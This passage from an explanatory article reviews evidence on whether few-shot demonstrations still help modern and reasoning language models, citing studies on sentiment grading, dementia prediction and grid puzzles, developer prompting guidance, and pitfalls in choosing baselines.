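The results are similar for models that process images. Dogan and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models gained little from demonstrations, and that adding written reasoning to the demonstrations often lowered the models' scores.

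### Reasoning models

Demonstrations might matter even less to reasoning models, because these models already write a long chain of thought. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the report that introduced the model, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". They advise users to describe the problem, specify the output format and include no demonstrations. They give no figures for the degradation, and their results include a reading-comprehension score obtained with three demonstrations.

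Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, found the opposite on one task. They asked models to sort Amazon reviews into five grades, from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive", with up to 50 randomly selected demonstrations. These are the percentages of correct answers for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
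|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 81.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 did better with demonstrations than without them at every number tested. The study covered seven models, including four smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. Five demonstrations lowered accuracy for four of the seven models and raised it for the other three, but all seven did better with 30 demonstrations than with none.

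The drop from 91.3% to 82.6% is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test reviews, since the test set had about 550 reviews and the margin of error is roughly 3 points. The cause is still unclear because Huang and Wang used only one random set for each number of demonstrations. Either the longer prompts lowered accuracy or the set of 30 happened to work unusually well, in which case the choice of demonstrations affected even a reasoning model's accuracy.

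The two reports may disagree because they tested different types of task. Most of DeepSeek's own benchmarks test mathematics, programming and general knowledge, where the model can find the answer by its own method. But a model can't work out by reasoning how the people who labelled these reviews separated "Positive" from "Strongly Positive". Huang and Wang's prompt named the five grades without explaining them, and GPT-4o labelled 39 of the 339 "Strongly Positive" reviews as "Positive". A sentence about how enthusiastic a "Strongly Positive" review must be might have replaced many of the demonstrations, but the study did not test this.

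Nor do all demonstrations of reasoning harm reasoning models, as Qwen3 14B's gains on geometry in Chung and colleagues' tests show.

### Tasks where examples still help

In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from health records who would develop Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. They used Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with and without five fixed demonstrations, each containing a record, an explanation and an estimated probability.

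The researchers measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who develops the disease than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The models averaged 0.552 with no demonstrations, 0.563 with a prompt to reason first, and 0.648 with the demonstrations, which took them from close to guessing to moderately informative. Models fine-tuned on the labels alone averaged 0.734.

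The demonstrations also led a model that reasoned first to base its risk predictions less on common conditions, such as high blood pressure and diabetes, and more on strokes and delirium, which are more specific to dementia. An instruction could list such warning signs, so the demonstrations may again have made up for missing information. Su and colleagues did not compare the demonstrations with such an instruction. They also used the same five demonstrations throughout, so their study gives no evidence about selection.

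Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, tested much newer models on a puzzle. In one version, 16 fruits occupy the squares of a 4-by-4 grid, which the model never sees. The prompt contains:

1. A list of 48 to 80 fruits, produced by moving at random from one square to a neighbouring one.
2. Six pairs of fruits, in which the second fruit is two squares to the right of the first.
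3. A new fruit, for which the model must name the partner.

To solve the puzzle properly, a model has to work out from the list which fruits are neighbours. Each demonstration is a complete puzzle with its answer, and the fruits are in different places each time, so the model can't copy an earlier answer. GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right with 32 demonstrations and its reasoning switched off. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus also improved substantially.

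Part of the improvement came from a shortcut. No fruit appears twice among the pairs and the answer, so the six pairs and the new fruit rule out 13 of the 16 fruits. A model that learned this from the demonstrations could guess among the remaining three and be right a third of the time. But the larger models became more accurate even among answers within those three. When the researchers shuffled the list of fruits in the final puzzle, which destroyed the information about neighbours, the three commercial models did clearly worse, so they were using the list as well as the shortcut.

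This shows that demonstrations can still make a large difference to a 2026 model, but the conditions favoured them. The models had to answer immediately, and the instruction was little more than "Complete the pattern". Matsutani and colleagues did not describe the rule in words because the list of fruits fits the grid equally well when the grid is rotated or reflected, so "right" has no fixed meaning. An instruction could still have explained that the fruits lie on a grid and that each pair skips one square.

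Performance also improved on other tasks, including choosing actions on websites and predicting legal moves in the board game Othello. The Othello prompt listed moves such as "C4" and "F5" without naming the game. Telling the model that the game was Othello might have helped as much as several demonstrations.

Some steps may be easier to show than to describe. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compares how much written reasoning helps with and without demonstrations. Demonstrations changed the result for only one dataset, in which the model has to assign people to teams. The prompt's explanation of how to get from the reasoning to the final answer was complicated, and the demonstrations clarified it.

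### What developers recommend

Anthropic still advises users to include examples. Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1, describes them as "one of the most reliable ways" to control the format, tone and structure of an answer. It recommends a few examples that closely match the intended use and vary enough to cover unusual cases. An earlier version of the advice favored examples more strongly, recommending three to five and adding, "More examples = better performance".

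For strict formats, Anthropic now suggests first asking the model for the structure, because its newer models can reliably follow complex schemas when told to. Developers can also use a feature that forces the output to fit a schema. These options remove one of the main reasons for including examples, but a model can still make mistakes within the schema. On a task like MTOP, it could choose the wrong name for a request even with the full list of permitted names.

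OpenAI puts more emphasis on instructions. Its *Using GPT-6.2* page offers ready-made instructions for matters such as writing style, finishing long tasks and coding conventions, and does not suggest adding demonstrations to them. For visual work, it recommends giving the model a reference image, since an image can convey details that are "hard to describe in words". The page covers one family of models, so the omission doesn't mean OpenAI advises against demonstrations in general.

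OpenAI also warns against carrying old prompts over to new models, and its *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to start with the smallest prompt that does the job. An example that an older model needed may be unnecessary for a newer one, and Mathstral's results show that it could even do harm. How much detail a prompt needs may also depend on the type of model. According to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, its GPT models benefit from more explicit instructions than its reasoning models do.

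Neither company publishes experiments with this advice, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But the companies see how their models behave in many uses, and most benchmarks don't measure tone or consistency. Anthropic's advice is compatible with the mathematics results, because a few examples can make answers more uniform without making the model better at solving problems.

### How baselines can mislead

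When developers report a new model's mathematics scores, they often prompt it with demonstrations from the dataset, which can make the model look worse than it is. Mathstral's developers reported 77.1% on GSM8K, but Pushkin and colleagues got 83.8% by giving the model only the problem.

A weak baseline also makes new methods look better than they are. If a new prompting method scored 82% with Mathstral, it would beat the best result from the dataset's demonstrations, 74.2%, by nearly 8 points, but it would score almost 2 points lower than giving the model the problem alone. Researchers can miss the same kind of loss when they compare selection methods only with one another or with random selection.

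A zero-shot baseline can be misleading too. The scoring fault that Cheng and colleagues found made zero-shot prompts look worse than they were, which exaggerated the value of demonstrations. A scoring rule that works for one prompt may miss correct answers from another, so researchers should report how many outputs had no valid answer, as Pushkin and colleagues did.

Randomly chosen examples are sometimes a stronger baseline than zero-shot prompting. In Wang and colleagues' classification tests, they clearly beat having no examples, although part of that gap may be because the instruction did not explain the labels. A fair test of a selection method would therefore compare it with both baselines, using the same detailed instruction in every prompt.
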